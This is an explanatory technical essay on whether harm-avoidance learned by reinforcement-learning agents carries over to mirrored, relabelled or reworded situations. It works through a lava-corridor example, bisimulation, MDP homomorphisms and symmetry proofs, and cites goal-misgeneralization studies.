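# Whether safety behaviour learned in one situation transfers to equivalent transformed situations

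## The question and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Engineers use it for games, robots, communication networks and, more recently, language models. They can also use it to train an agent out of a harmful action by giving that action a low score every time. But during training the agent meets the hazard in a particular form, such as on one side or under one name. It may later meet the same hazard mirrored, rotated, relabelled or reworded. Whether it still avoids the harmful action depends on several things that are easy to confuse, and an example with a corridor three cells long is enough to distinguish them.

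### States, actions, rewards and costs

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its current situation, and takes one of the actions open to it. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number for how well the step served the task. Nobody tells the agent what the correct action would have been. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who gets no instructions about the angle of the handlebars and learns by falling off.

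A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, either as a single action or as probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 received fifteen steps later counts as 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of the next state together form a Markov decision process (MDP) if the current state contains everything that affects what happens next.

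Researchers can track harm with a signal separate from the reward, called the cost. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), the cost is 1 whenever a safety violation occurs, and the running total must stay under a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit, and the agent must find the policy that earns the most reward while staying within all the limits. Researchers can also subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the harm. Bista gives the example of drones that serve as flying base stations, with a reward that adds up service quality and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and rule violations. If the safety weights are too small, the learned policy may break the rules because doing so earns more reward.

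### How training produces a policy

Value-based methods estimate, for each state s and action a, the return Q(s, a) that follows from taking a in s. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the classic method of this family, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor and η a step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions that led to a high return become more probable. The best-known deep-learning versions are DQN (deep Q-network), which is value-based, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is a policy-gradient method.

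Either way, the agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Bista points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, which is one reason developers train in simulators. But in a simulator, the agent sees only the layouts that somebody built into it.

In a small problem, the agent can keep its estimates in a lookup table with one entry per state and action. Entries for a state it never visited stay at their starting values. In a large problem, a neural network replaces the table and uses the same weights for all states. Training on some states therefore also shapes the network's outputs for states the agent never visited, but the agent has no experience to check those outputs against.

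### The corridor

Take a corridor of three cells. The agent starts in the middle and can step left or right. One end cell holds lava, with reward −1 and cost 1. The other end holds the goal, with reward +1 and cost 0. Either step ends the episode. (The rewards follow the lava gridworlds of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019).)

In training the lava is always on the left. The agent tries both moves a few times and settles on stepping right, which is correct. At least three rules fit that behaviour:

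| Rule | Lava on the left (training) | Lava on the right (mirrored) |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | reward +1, cost 0 | reward −1, cost 1 |
| Go away from lava | reward +1, cost 0 | reward +1, cost 0 |
| Go towards the goal | reward +1, cost 0 | reward +1, cost 0 |

More training in the same corridor does not help, because all three rules take the same step every time and collect the same reward. The reward itself is correct, since −1 for lava is right in both corridors. The mirrored corridor distinguishes "always go right" from the other two rules, but it cannot separate "go away from lava" from "go towards the goal". Adding a cell and putting the goal behind the lava could separate them, because an agent that heads for the goal would then walk through the lava.

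Suppose an agent uses a lookup table in which the state records the full layout, all estimates start at 0 and η is one half. After three tries of each move, the entries for the training corridor are −0.875 for left and +0.875 for right. Both entries for the mirrored corridor are still 0, so the agent's safety there depends on how the program breaks ties. If the state instead records only the agent's position, "middle cell", the two corridors share one pair of entries, and the agent steps into the lava every time in the mirrored corridor. Murphy calls the general problem perceptual aliasing, where one observation stands for several places, each of which may require a different action.

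Real agents have learned something very like "always go right". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin worth 10 points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The training levels varied a great deal in other ways, and the agents coped well with obstacles in layouts they had never seen, so the problem was the lack of variety in the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere.

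One can treat the two corridors as two environments, or as two starting states of a single larger MDP, where training visits only one of these states. The single MDP is more convenient here because a symmetry of an MDP maps the MDP to itself.

### Three kinds of transformation

The mirrored corridor is an example of a symmetry of the world. One map swaps the ends of the corridor, and another swaps the actions "left" and "right". Together they preserve every transition probability and reward, so "left" in the training corridor and "right" in the mirrored one both lead to lava, with a reward of −1. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues) describes the same structure in full for the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the mirror flips the sign of all four and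 swaps the two pushes. *Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) gives an example with rotation, in which moving down in a maze is equivalent to moving left in the same maze after a quarter turn clockwise. A policy is equivariant if it follows such a symmetry by choosing the transformed action in the transformed state. "Go away from lava" is equivariant under the mirror, but "always go right" is not, because it chooses the same action in both corridors.

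Relabelling actions or observations poses a different problem. Suppose the agent presses button 0 to move left and button 1 to move right, and a technician swaps the wires. The lava is still on the left and the agent's view is identical to the one in training, so it presses 1, which now moves it into the lava. Even an agent that had learned to move away from lava would make this mistake, because it had learned which button to press under the old wiring. No policy that depends only on the current view can be right both before and after the swap. The agent would need some evidence about the wiring, such as the result of a harmless trial move somewhere else.

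A transformation can also change the colours an agent observes, for example by swapping them so that the lava is green and the goal is red. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. An agent that relies on colour might pass every mirror test but fail when the colours are swapped.

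The last kind changes the description of the task but not the task itself. The corridor, buttons and lava stay the same, but the agent receives the state in another form, such as distances in feet instead of metres, a map instead of a camera view, or different wording for the same instruction. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) gave a language model the same maze as a tree drawn in text characters and as a list of connections. Redescribing and relabelling are both reparametrisations, but relabelling gives old names new meanings, while a new description may include inputs the agent has never encountered.

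The choice of description matters even if it never changes, because it affects what the agent learns. Take the smallest policy network there is, a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant term, and turns the total z into a probability of going right, 1/(1 + e^−z). Here are two ways to describe the corridor to it:

- The signed code has one number per end, −1 for lava and +1 for the goal. The training corridor is (−1, +1) and its mirror image (+1, −1).
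- The checklist code has four entries: lava left, goal right, lava right, goal left. The training corridor is (1, 1, 0, 0) and its mirror image (0, 0, 1, 1).

All weights start at zero. Policy-gradient training in a single state changes each weight in proportion to its input, so after some training the signed network has weights (−k, k) and the checklist network (k, k, 0, 0), both with a constant term of k. In the training corridor z is 3k for both, so they go right with the same probability throughout training. In the mirrored corridor the signed network has z = −k − k + k = −k and is more likely to go left, towards the goal. In the checklist network only the constant term contributes, so z = k and it is more likely to go right, towards the lava. At k = 1 both networks go right 95 per cent of the time in training. In the mirrored corridor the signed network steps into the lava 27 per cent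 of the time and the checklist network 73 per cent, although both had the same rewards, experience and learning rule.

### Three questions

Whether the two situations are equivalent depends on the situations and the definition of equivalence, not on how any agent was trained. The two corridors are equivalent if the definition allows the actions to be swapped. If "left" has to match "left", they are not equivalent, because the same move earns −1 in one and +1 in the other.

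A symmetry of an MDP preserves transitions and rewards but need not preserve cost, so two equivalent situations can differ in harm. If a vase stands in the mirrored corridor, in the way of the step to the goal, that step now breaks the vase, at a cost of 1. The mirror is still a perfect symmetry of the MDP, because the goal still gives +1, the lava still gives −1, and the transitions are unchanged. Gaps between reward and harm are common enough that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built test environments around them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent's reward depends only on reaching a goal quickly, but a performance score hidden from the agent also deducts 5 points for a box left against a wall and 10 for a box left in a corner, where the agent cannot get it out again.

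The question is whether the trained policy treats the situations alike, meaning that it takes the mirrored action in the mirrored state. A policy of always going right fails this test because it takes the same action in both corridors. Symmetric tasks do have an equivariant solution. For episodes of fixed length, Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* that if the action values satisfy the optimality equation and are invariant under the symmetry, the policy that picks the best-valued action is equivariant. Training may not find it, though. Deac and colleagues write that most deep reinforcement learning agents would act differently in equivalent states unless they had observed enough data.

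Good performance also does not show whether a network represents equivalent situations similarly. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents with nearly identical networks on the same maze until both solved it. The DQN network had similar representations for states that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, while the PPO network had similar representations for states that shared the same best action.

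Whether learned avoidance carries over depends on all three answers, because a single no can make it fail even when the other two are yes. "Always go right" fails only on the policy question. The corridor with the vase fails on the harm question, because an agent that follows the mirror faithfully breaks the vase. Equivalence would fail if the mirrored corridor had a conveyor belt that carried the agent to the right whatever it did. Lava would still have a cost of 1, and the policy would still pick "left", as it should in a mirror image, but the agent would end up in the lava.

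## Formal definitions of equivalent situations

The main definitions of equivalence differ in how they treat action labels. Bisimulation compares states under identically labelled actions, while an MDP homomorphism lets the labels change from state to state. Of two looser definitions, one compares only the expected return and the other compares only the chosen action.

The two corridors can be treated as a single MDP with three states. T is the middle cell with the lava on the left, as in training, and M is the middle cell with the lava on the right. E is the state after the episode ends, where every action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to E.

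### Bisimulation

Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, define a bisimulation as an equivalence relation on the states, which amounts to sorting them into classes. Whenever two states s and t are in the same class, two conditions must hold for every action a and every class C:

R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

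R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s, and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. An agent that takes the same actions from either of two bisimilar states collects the same rewards with the same probabilities over any number of steps.

T and M fail bisimulation's reward condition because "left" earns −1 in T and +1 in M. But bisimulation does merge states that differ only in irrelevant details. For example, if the state recorded wall colour, a version of T with green walls would be bisimilar to the unpainted version.

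The transition condition matters when rewards first differ more than one step ahead. Suppose each corridor has five cells, with lava at one end and the goal at the other. From the middle cell, both moves earn 0 in both layouts, so the two middle cells satisfy the reward condition. But moving left leads to a cell beside the lava in the training layout and to a cell beside the goal in the mirrored one. Moving left again earns a different reward in each layout, so those two cells belong to different classes, and so do the middle cells.

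This may look circular, since whether two states belong together depends on whether their successors do. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) deals with this by adapting an algorithm for simplifying finite-state machines. The algorithm starts from a coarse partition, such as one that groups states with the same rewards. It then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of reaching some other block, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. In the five-cell example, the two middle cells start in the same block as E, because all three earn 0 whatever the agent does. The first round of splitting separates them, and all seven states end up in blocks of their own. Bisimulation therefore merges no states, even though half of the task is redundant.

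Robin Milner and David Park developed bisimulation around 1980 to decide when two computing processes behave alike. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou later extended it to processes with probabilities. In 2003, Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig gave a full treatment of the version for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which includes rewards.

### Symmetries and homomorphisms

A symmetry of an MDP consists of a map f that permutes the states and, for each state s, a map gₛ that permutes the actions. van der Pol and colleagues require that, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

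R(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

The mirror satisfies both equations if f swaps T and M and leaves E unchanged, and gₛ swaps "left" and "right". The pair (T, left) then becomes (M, right). The symmetry matches T with M, although they are not bisimilar.

The subscript in gₛ means that the relabelling may differ from state to state, so it also covers the rewired buttons. If the state records the wiring, "lava left, old wiring" and "lava left, new wiring" are two states, and the relabelling can match button 0 in the first with button 1 in the second. The two states are equivalent even if the agent cannot observe the wiring, because the definitions apply to MDP states, which may contain more than the agent observes.

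Zinkevich and Balch (2001) gave an early definition of this kind in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*. They used equivalence relations on state-action pairs, and counted two states as symmetric if they have symmetric actions. They also proved that the optimal action values of a symmetric MDP are symmetric, and suggested copying each learned value to its symmetric partners. In the lookup table of the three-cell corridor, this would copy the −0.875 for "left" in T to "right" in M, and the +0.875 for "right" in T to "left" in M, so the agent would avoid the lava in a corridor it had never entered. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) discusses their definition in the context of games with several players.

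In the same year, Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto introduced MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in full. A homomorphism maps an MDP to another one that is usually smaller. Again there is a map f for states and a map gₛ for the actions in each state, but now several states may land on the same image, and so may several actions. With a bar for the smaller MDP, the conditions are

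R̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s″ that have the same image as s′. If every gₛ leaves the labels as they are, these are just the conditions for bisimulation. Ravindran shows that two MDPs with the same actions have a bisimulation between them exactly when label-preserving homomorphisms map both to some common MDP.

Every symmetry yields a homomorphism that maps each state-action pair and its transformed versions to the same image, but not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry. In an example from Ravindran, the only action available in a starting state leads to one of three intermediate states, each of which leads to the goal with a reward of +1. If the three are equally likely, any permutation of them is a symmetry. If their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the only symmetry is the identity, because swapping any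 two would change a transition probability. It still makes no difference which one the agent passes through, so a homomorphism merges all three in both cases, as does bisimulation. Symmetry and bisimulation thus each merge states that the other keeps separate, and homomorphisms allow both kinds of merging.

### The quotient and lifted policies

Merging equivalent state-action pairs gives a smaller MDP, called the quotient. The corridor's quotient has two states, K, which stands for both T and M, and the end state E. The actions in K are "towards the lava", with reward −1, and "towards the goal", with reward +1. In E both original actions do the same thing, so they become one. The original MDP had six state-action pairs and the quotient has three. For the five-cell corridors, the quotient reduces the number of pairs from fourteen to seven.

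The best policy in K is to go towards the goal. To use it in the original corridors, one has to translate it back, which researchers call lifting. If π̄ is a policy on the quotient, the lifted policy π chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = π̄(gₛ(a) | f(s)) / n

where n is the number of actions in s that have the same image as a. In T and M each action has its own image, so n is 1. A policy that goes towards the goal with probability 0.95 becomes one that goes right in T and left in M, each with probability 0.95. In E, where two actions share one image, each gets half. Any other division would do just as well there, and the equal split only serves to make the lifted policy unique.

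Lifting a policy from this quotient cannot produce "always go right", because going right leads towards the goal in T and towards the lava in M, and the quotient has only one state for both. Van der Pol and colleagues prove this in general. When the merging comes from a group of symmetries, a state-action pair and its transformed version have the same image and the same n, so the lifted policy gives them the same probability. Every lifted policy is therefore equivariant, even an unsafe one. For example, lifting "towards the lava" gives an agent that steps into the lava in both corridors.

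### Why merging leaves the optimal values unchanged

A quotient would be of little use if its best policy were not also best in the original MDP. The central theorem rules this out. Under any homomorphism, for every state s and action a,

Q\*(s, a) = Q̄\*(f(s), gₛ(a))

where Q\* is the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Ravindran proves it by extending an argument that Givan, Dean and Greig had made for bisimulation. The proof looks at what an agent can earn in a limited number of steps and then lets the number grow. Let Q₀(s, a) be the reward for a single action, and let Qₘ(s, a) be the best expected return when m more actions follow:

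Qₘ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Qₘ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ in s′. For m = 0 the two MDPs agree, because a homomorphism preserves rewards. Suppose they agree for m − 1. Then all next states with the same image have the same maximum, so we can group them and add their probabilities. By the transition condition, the total for each group equals the probability of reaching the image in the quotient. The two sums are therefore equal, so the MDPs agree for m. As m grows, Qₘ approaches Q\*, which proves the theorem.

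Equivalent state-action pairs therefore have the same optimal value. In the corridor, (T, right) and (M, left) both have optimal value +1, and (T, left) and (M, right) both have optimal value −1. Lifting an optimal policy from the quotient also gives an optimal policy, because an action has the highest value in its state exactly when its image has the highest value in the corresponding quotient state.

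Panangaden and colleagues extend both results to continuous states and actions, such as the angles and forces in a robot arm, where a symmetry may be a rotation by any amount. They also show that every policy on the quotient has the same value as its lifted version. For example, the policy that goes towards the goal with probability 0.95 has an expected return of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in K, T and M. All of these results are about reward, not cost.

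### Same value or same action

Two states are value equivalent if they have the same optimal expected return, and policy equivalent if the optimal policy chooses the same action in both. Both definitions treat some states as equivalent that bisimulation and homomorphisms treat as different. The table compares T with four other corridors.

| Compared with T (lava left, goal right) | Bisimilar | Equivalent under a homomorphism | Same optimal value | Same best action |
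|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls painted green | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| M, the mirror image | no | yes | yes | no |
| Left end empty, reward 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shallow lava, reward −0.2, in place of the goal | no | no | no | yes |

The corridor with an empty left end is value equivalent to T because the best move earns +1 in both. The optimal value depends only on what the best move earns, so it does not reflect the lava that this move avoids. The corridor with shallow lava on the right is policy equivalent to T because going right is the best move in both, although it earns +1 in T and −0.2 in the corridor with shallow lava.

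M fails the "same best action" test because "same" here means the same label. Ravindran defines policy equivalence on state-action pairs instead, so (T, right) matches (M, left).

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put the definitions of equivalence that keep action labels fixed into a single scheme. Walsh, Li and Littman restate it in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* as five rules for merging states. The strictest is bisimulation. The others merge states that agree on the action values under every policy, on the optimal action values, on the best action and its value, or on the best action alone. The optimal policy for the merged MDP is also optimal in the original under the first four rules, but may not be under the fifth.

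An agent at a fork in the path can choose the wrong branch if states are merged only because they share a best action. One branch leads to T. The other gives a reward of 0.5 on the way and leads to the corridor with shallow lava. Without discounting, the first branch is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent should take the first. Merging the two corridors because "right" is best in both keeps the agent's choices inside them correct, but it also gives them the same value. The second branch then looks better by 0.5, so an agent that plans with the merged MDP takes it and ends up in the shallow lava.

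Merging states that share both the best action and its value avoids this problem, but it can disturb learning. T and the corridor with the empty left end would share one entry for "left", which moves towards −1 when the agent tries "left" in T and towards 0 when it does so in the other state. The value it settles at depends on how often the agent tries "left" in each. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning with this rule may never converge unless the agent's behaviour during training is fixed, although the action with the highest value is optimal either way.

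In realistic tasks the notions can differ greatly. Halvagal and colleagues found that 30 per cent of pairs of states in their maze had the same optimal action, while only 2.4 per cent were equivalent under the maze's symmetries. Of the symmetric pairs, 62 per cent shared an optimal action. In the other 38 per cent, as with T and M, the right response had a different label in each state. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared an optimal action were symmetric. When a trained agent responds in the same way to two situations, this is therefore weak evidence that they are equivalent.

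The looser notions are also harder to check. One can check bisimulation or a homomorphism directly against the rewards and transition probabilities, but Ravindran points out that one usually has to solve the task before knowing which states have the same optimal value.

### The difficulty of finding symmetries

A proposed symmetry is easy to check against the two equations, but finding one is much harder. Twenty states already have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, and each may come with a huge number of ways to relabel the actions.

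Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) showed in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding symmetries in a fully known MDP is as hard as graph isomorphism. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. At the time, nobody knew a method for solving it that was guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by some fixed power of the size of the problem.

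To find the symmetries of an MDP, one can draw it as a graph, with states as points and with transition probabilities and rewards as weights on the lines. The action labels complicate the search, since a symmetry may permute them differently in each state. Sorting the numbers on each line by size removes the labels, and a graph solver can then look for symmetries of the resulting graph. A last step finds the action relabellings that fit these symmetries. One can also turn any graph into a very simple MDP, so finding MDP symmetries is at least as hard as finding graph symmetries. In practice, though, existing graph solvers are fast on typical cases.

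Merging equivalent states is easier than finding the symmetries behind them. Ravindran extends Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm from states to state-action pairs, and the extended algorithm finds the smallest quotient in polynomial time. It only has to compare the probabilities of reaching each block. Testing for a symmetry requires knowing which individual state corresponds to which, but this correspondence is what the search is trying to find. Polynomial time can still be too long because each added feature multiplies the number of states. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states.

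These definitions assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, and two estimates will almost never be exactly equal even if the true values are. The agent therefore needs a notion of approximate equivalence. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* proposes one, and Taylor's *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* constructs a distance between states. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003) proves that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one within some tolerance is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve many other problems for which no such method is known. Deciding whether two given MDPs are exactly equivalent takes only polynomial time.

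An agent trained with the lava always on the left has no data on either move in M, so no amount of computation on its own experience can establish that M mirrors T. That information has to come from elsewhere, usually the designer. Ravindran thinks designers can realistically provide it for a large family of tasks, where a superficial look at the problem is enough to find the symmetries.

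## What exact equivalence guarantees about harm

The theorems about quotients and lifted policies concern reward. A similar theorem holds for cost, but it needs one premise about cost and another about the policy, and neither follows from an equivalence defined on rewards.

### Equal cost in a state and its image

As before, let f permute the states and gₛ the actions in state s. Write C(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in s. Suppose that for all states s and s′ and every action a,

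P(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

C(f(s), gₛ(a)) = C(s, a)

π(gₛ(a) | f(s)) = π(a | s)

In words, the transitions and the cost are invariant and the policy π is equivariant. Reward appears nowhere.

Let Jₘ(s) be the expected total cost over the next m steps if the agent starts in s and follows π. With no steps left it is 0. Otherwise

Jₘ(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₘ₋₁(s′) ]

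where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The claim is that Jₘ(f(s)) = Jₘ(s) for every state and every m. Cioba and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward by working backwards from the end of the episode, and their argument also works for cost:

1. With no steps left, both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds for m − 1 steps. Write out the formula for the transformed state, with b for its actions and t for the states that may follow:
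   Jₘ(f(s)) = Σ π(b | f(s)) [ C(f(s), b) + Σ P(t | f(s), b) Jₘ₋₁(t) ]
3. Because gₛ permutes the actions, each b equals gₛ(a) for exactly one a. Likewise, each t equals f(s′) for exactly one s′. Substituting gives
   Jₘ(f(s)) = Σ π(gₛ(a) | f(s)) [ C(f(s), gₛ(a)) + Σ P(f(s′) | f(s), gₛ(a)) Jₘ₋₁(f(s′)) ]
4. The three premises turn the policy, cost and transition terms into those for s. The assumption about m − 1 steps turns Jₘ₋₁(f(s′)) into Jₘ₋₁(s′). The result is the formula for Jₘ(s).

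The result still holds with a discount factor in front of the inner sum, and letting m grow without bound extends the discounted result to tasks without a fixed end.

Cioba and colleagues also point out that under an equivariant policy, a whole run and its transformed version have the same probability and the same return. If the state and action determine the cost of each step, the same reasoning gives the total cost the same distribution from the original state and the transformed one, not just the same average. The agent is then equally likely to cause at least one violation from either state, and equally likely to exceed any given limit on total cost.

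Suppose a policy in the corridor steps away from the lava with probability 0.95. In T, where the lava is on the left, it goes left with probability 0.05, so its expected cost is 0.05. In the mirror image M, it goes right with probability 0.05, so its expected cost is the same. If an agent gets through 300 independent runs in T without harm, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of harm there is below 1 per cent. If the three premises hold, the same bound applies to M without any runs there.

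Equal cost need not be low cost, since "go towards the lava" also satisfies all three premises.

"Always go right" causes more harm in M than in T because it breaks the policy premise, since π(right | T) is 1 and π(left | M) is 0. A policy can also break this premise only partly. At k = 1, the small network with the signed code steps into the lava 5 per cent of the time in T and 27 per cent in M. The gap is caused by the network's constant term, which pushes the agent to the right in both corridors. Without that term and with the same weights, the network would step into the lava 12 per cent of the time in each corridor. The harm would then be equal, but the agent would be less safe in T, the training corridor.

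The premises only have to hold in states the agent can reach under its policy. If the two layouts differ in a side room that the policy never enters from either starting point, the terms for that room have probability zero and add nothing to the sums.

### A vase that the reward leaves out

We can test the cost premise by giving the agent a third action, "stop", which ends the episode with reward 0 and cost 0. Let V be the mirrored corridor with the vase in the way of the step to the goal.

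| Move | Reward in T and V | Cost in T | Cost in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the lava | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the goal | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The mirror, which maps "stop" to itself, is still a symmetry of the MDP, so an equivalence defined on rewards merges the two layouts into one state of the quotient. The best policy in the quotient goes towards the goal. When lifted back to the original MDP, this policy goes right in T, with a cost of 0, and left in V, with a cost of 1. The policy is equivariant and the transitions match, so only the premise about cost fails.

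Merging the layouts also rules out the correct behaviour. An agent that must cause no harm should go right in T and stop in V. But lifted policies are equivariant, so the only one that never causes harm stops in both. It gives up a reward of 1 in T, where nothing is in the way. A designer who builds this symmetry into an agent must therefore accept either a broken vase in V or the lost reward in T.

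Bisimulation has the same problem even without mirroring. Suppose the vase is in front of the goal in T. Every action still earns the same reward and ends the episode, so T with the vase is bisimilar to T without it. But going right causes 1 unit of harm with the vase and 0 without it.

Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward does not solve this, because different combinations of reward and penalty can give the same total. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is 1. Breaking a vase to reach a goal worth 2 then yields 2 − 1 = 1, the same as reaching a goal worth 1 with no vase in the way. If the layouts are otherwise alike, an equivalence defined on the penalised reward merges them, although reaching the goal breaks a vase in only one of them.

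Keeping reward and cost as two separate numbers and requiring both to match solves this problem. Ravindran's splitting algorithm for state-action pairs would then put (T, right) and (V, left) in different blocks from the start. Optimal behaviour under a safety constraint can also be symmetric if the constraint is symmetric. For example, *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes a theorem of this kind for controllers whose safety constraint is a barrier function, which defines the states the controller must stay within.

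Matching the costs only helps with harms included in the cost. If the designer never thought of vases, C is 0 for breaking one, and T and V pass the check for both reward and cost. The guarantee of equal recorded cost still holds, but the actual damage differs.

### Ties between optimal actions

The policy premise would need no separate check if every optimal policy satisfied it. Optimal values are invariant under a symmetry. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer from this, in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, that the best action in the transformed state is the transformed best action, so the optimal policy is equivariant. This works if each state has a single best action. If several actions tie for best, the argument does not determine which one the agent takes.

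In layout A, a corridor has a goal worth +1 at each end and a vase in front of the right-hand goal. Layout B is its mirror image, with the vase on the left. This time the symmetry preserves transitions, rewards and costs. Moving left and moving right are both optimal in either layout, because the reward does not depend on the vase. If the agent breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, which is "left", it reaches the goal in A without touching the vase, at a cost of 0, but breaks the vase in B, at a cost of 1. Its policy is optimal in both layouts but not equivariant, and a tester who had seen it only in A would have found nothing wrong.

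Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, state more carefully that a symmetric MDP has at least one equivariant optimal policy. They first show that transforming a state transforms its set of best actions in the same way. An agent that chooses among its best actions with equal probability is therefore equivariant. It breaks the vase half the time in both A and B.

Zhen and colleagues also give a proof for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. They fix an order on the actions and have the agent take whichever of its best actions comes first. They assume that the transformation preserves this order, but swapping left and right reverses it. The program that always takes "left" follows their rule and fails in B.

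In some states, no deterministic equivariant policy can avoid harm. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pillar, with equal room on both sides. The scene is its own mirror image, and mirroring turns a steering angle θ into −θ. A deterministic equivariant policy must therefore choose θ = −θ, which means steering at angle 0, into the pillar. Gaussian policies, which Zhen and colleagues describe as typical for continuous actions, have a similar problem. They draw the action from a bell curve, which equivariance forces to be centred on 0, so steering into the pillar becomes the most likely choice. To avoid the pillar reliably, the robot needs either a policy that picks a side at random or one that is not exactly equivariant.

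How an agent breaks ties affects harm when the tied actions lead to different costs. If every optimal policy has the same expected cost from each state, tie-breaking makes no difference. That cost is also the same in a state and its image, because one of those policies is equivariant. In layouts A and B, the tied moves lead to different costs. The best rule here is to choose the tied action with the lowest expected cost, which avoids the vase in both layouts. This rule treats the layouts alike because the cost is invariant.

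A trained agent will rarely have two exactly equal estimates, but the problem remains. In A, it might estimate 1.01 for left and 0.99 for right. The true values are equal, so the difference is estimation error, and the errors in B need not mirror those in A. Planners that randomly sample a limited number of action sequences and keep the best have a similar problem. *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2024) therefore requires the sampled sequences to transform with the situation.

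### Which properties carry over to an abstraction

So far we have compared two states of one system, but an engineer may want to check a small abstraction of a system and trust the result for the full one. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) proves general theorems about which properties carry over between the two. Its framework covers value functions, bisimulation and safety, and safety is the simplest case.

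In this setting, each state produces an observation, and each action gives probabilities for the next state. The abstraction is a map φ from full states to abstract states. It must preserve observations exactly and, for each action, the probabilities of reaching each abstract state. Once the engineer fixes a policy, the system runs with no further actions to choose.

Next, the engineer marks every observation as safe or unsafe. A set H of states passes the safety test if two things hold:

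- Every state in H has a safe observation.
- From every state in H, the next state is again in H with probability 1.

An agent that starts in such a set stays safe forever. In the corridor, the two ends must now be separate states because the observation shows whether the agent is in the lava. If the agent always steps away from the lava, the set made up of T and the goal end passes the test. If it steps away with probability 0.95, no set containing T passes, even though the expected cost is only 0.05, because the test treats small and large risks alike.

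Zhang and colleagues present two main theorems for abstractions of this kind. Both go from the full system to the abstract one:

- **Safe verification.** Take a set of abstract states and collect all the full states that φ maps into it. If the collected set passes in the full system, the abstract set passes in the abstraction. For this theorem φ must be surjective, meaning that every abstract state is the image of at least one full state.
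- **Safe construction.** If a set of full states passes, the set of their images passes in the abstraction. This holds whether or not φ is surjective.

Verification needs surjectivity because, without it, the abstraction could contain a lava state that corresponds to nothing in the full system. If the abstract set included this unsafe state, the collected set of full states would not change, so it would still pass. Construction avoids this because it only includes abstract states that are images of full ones.

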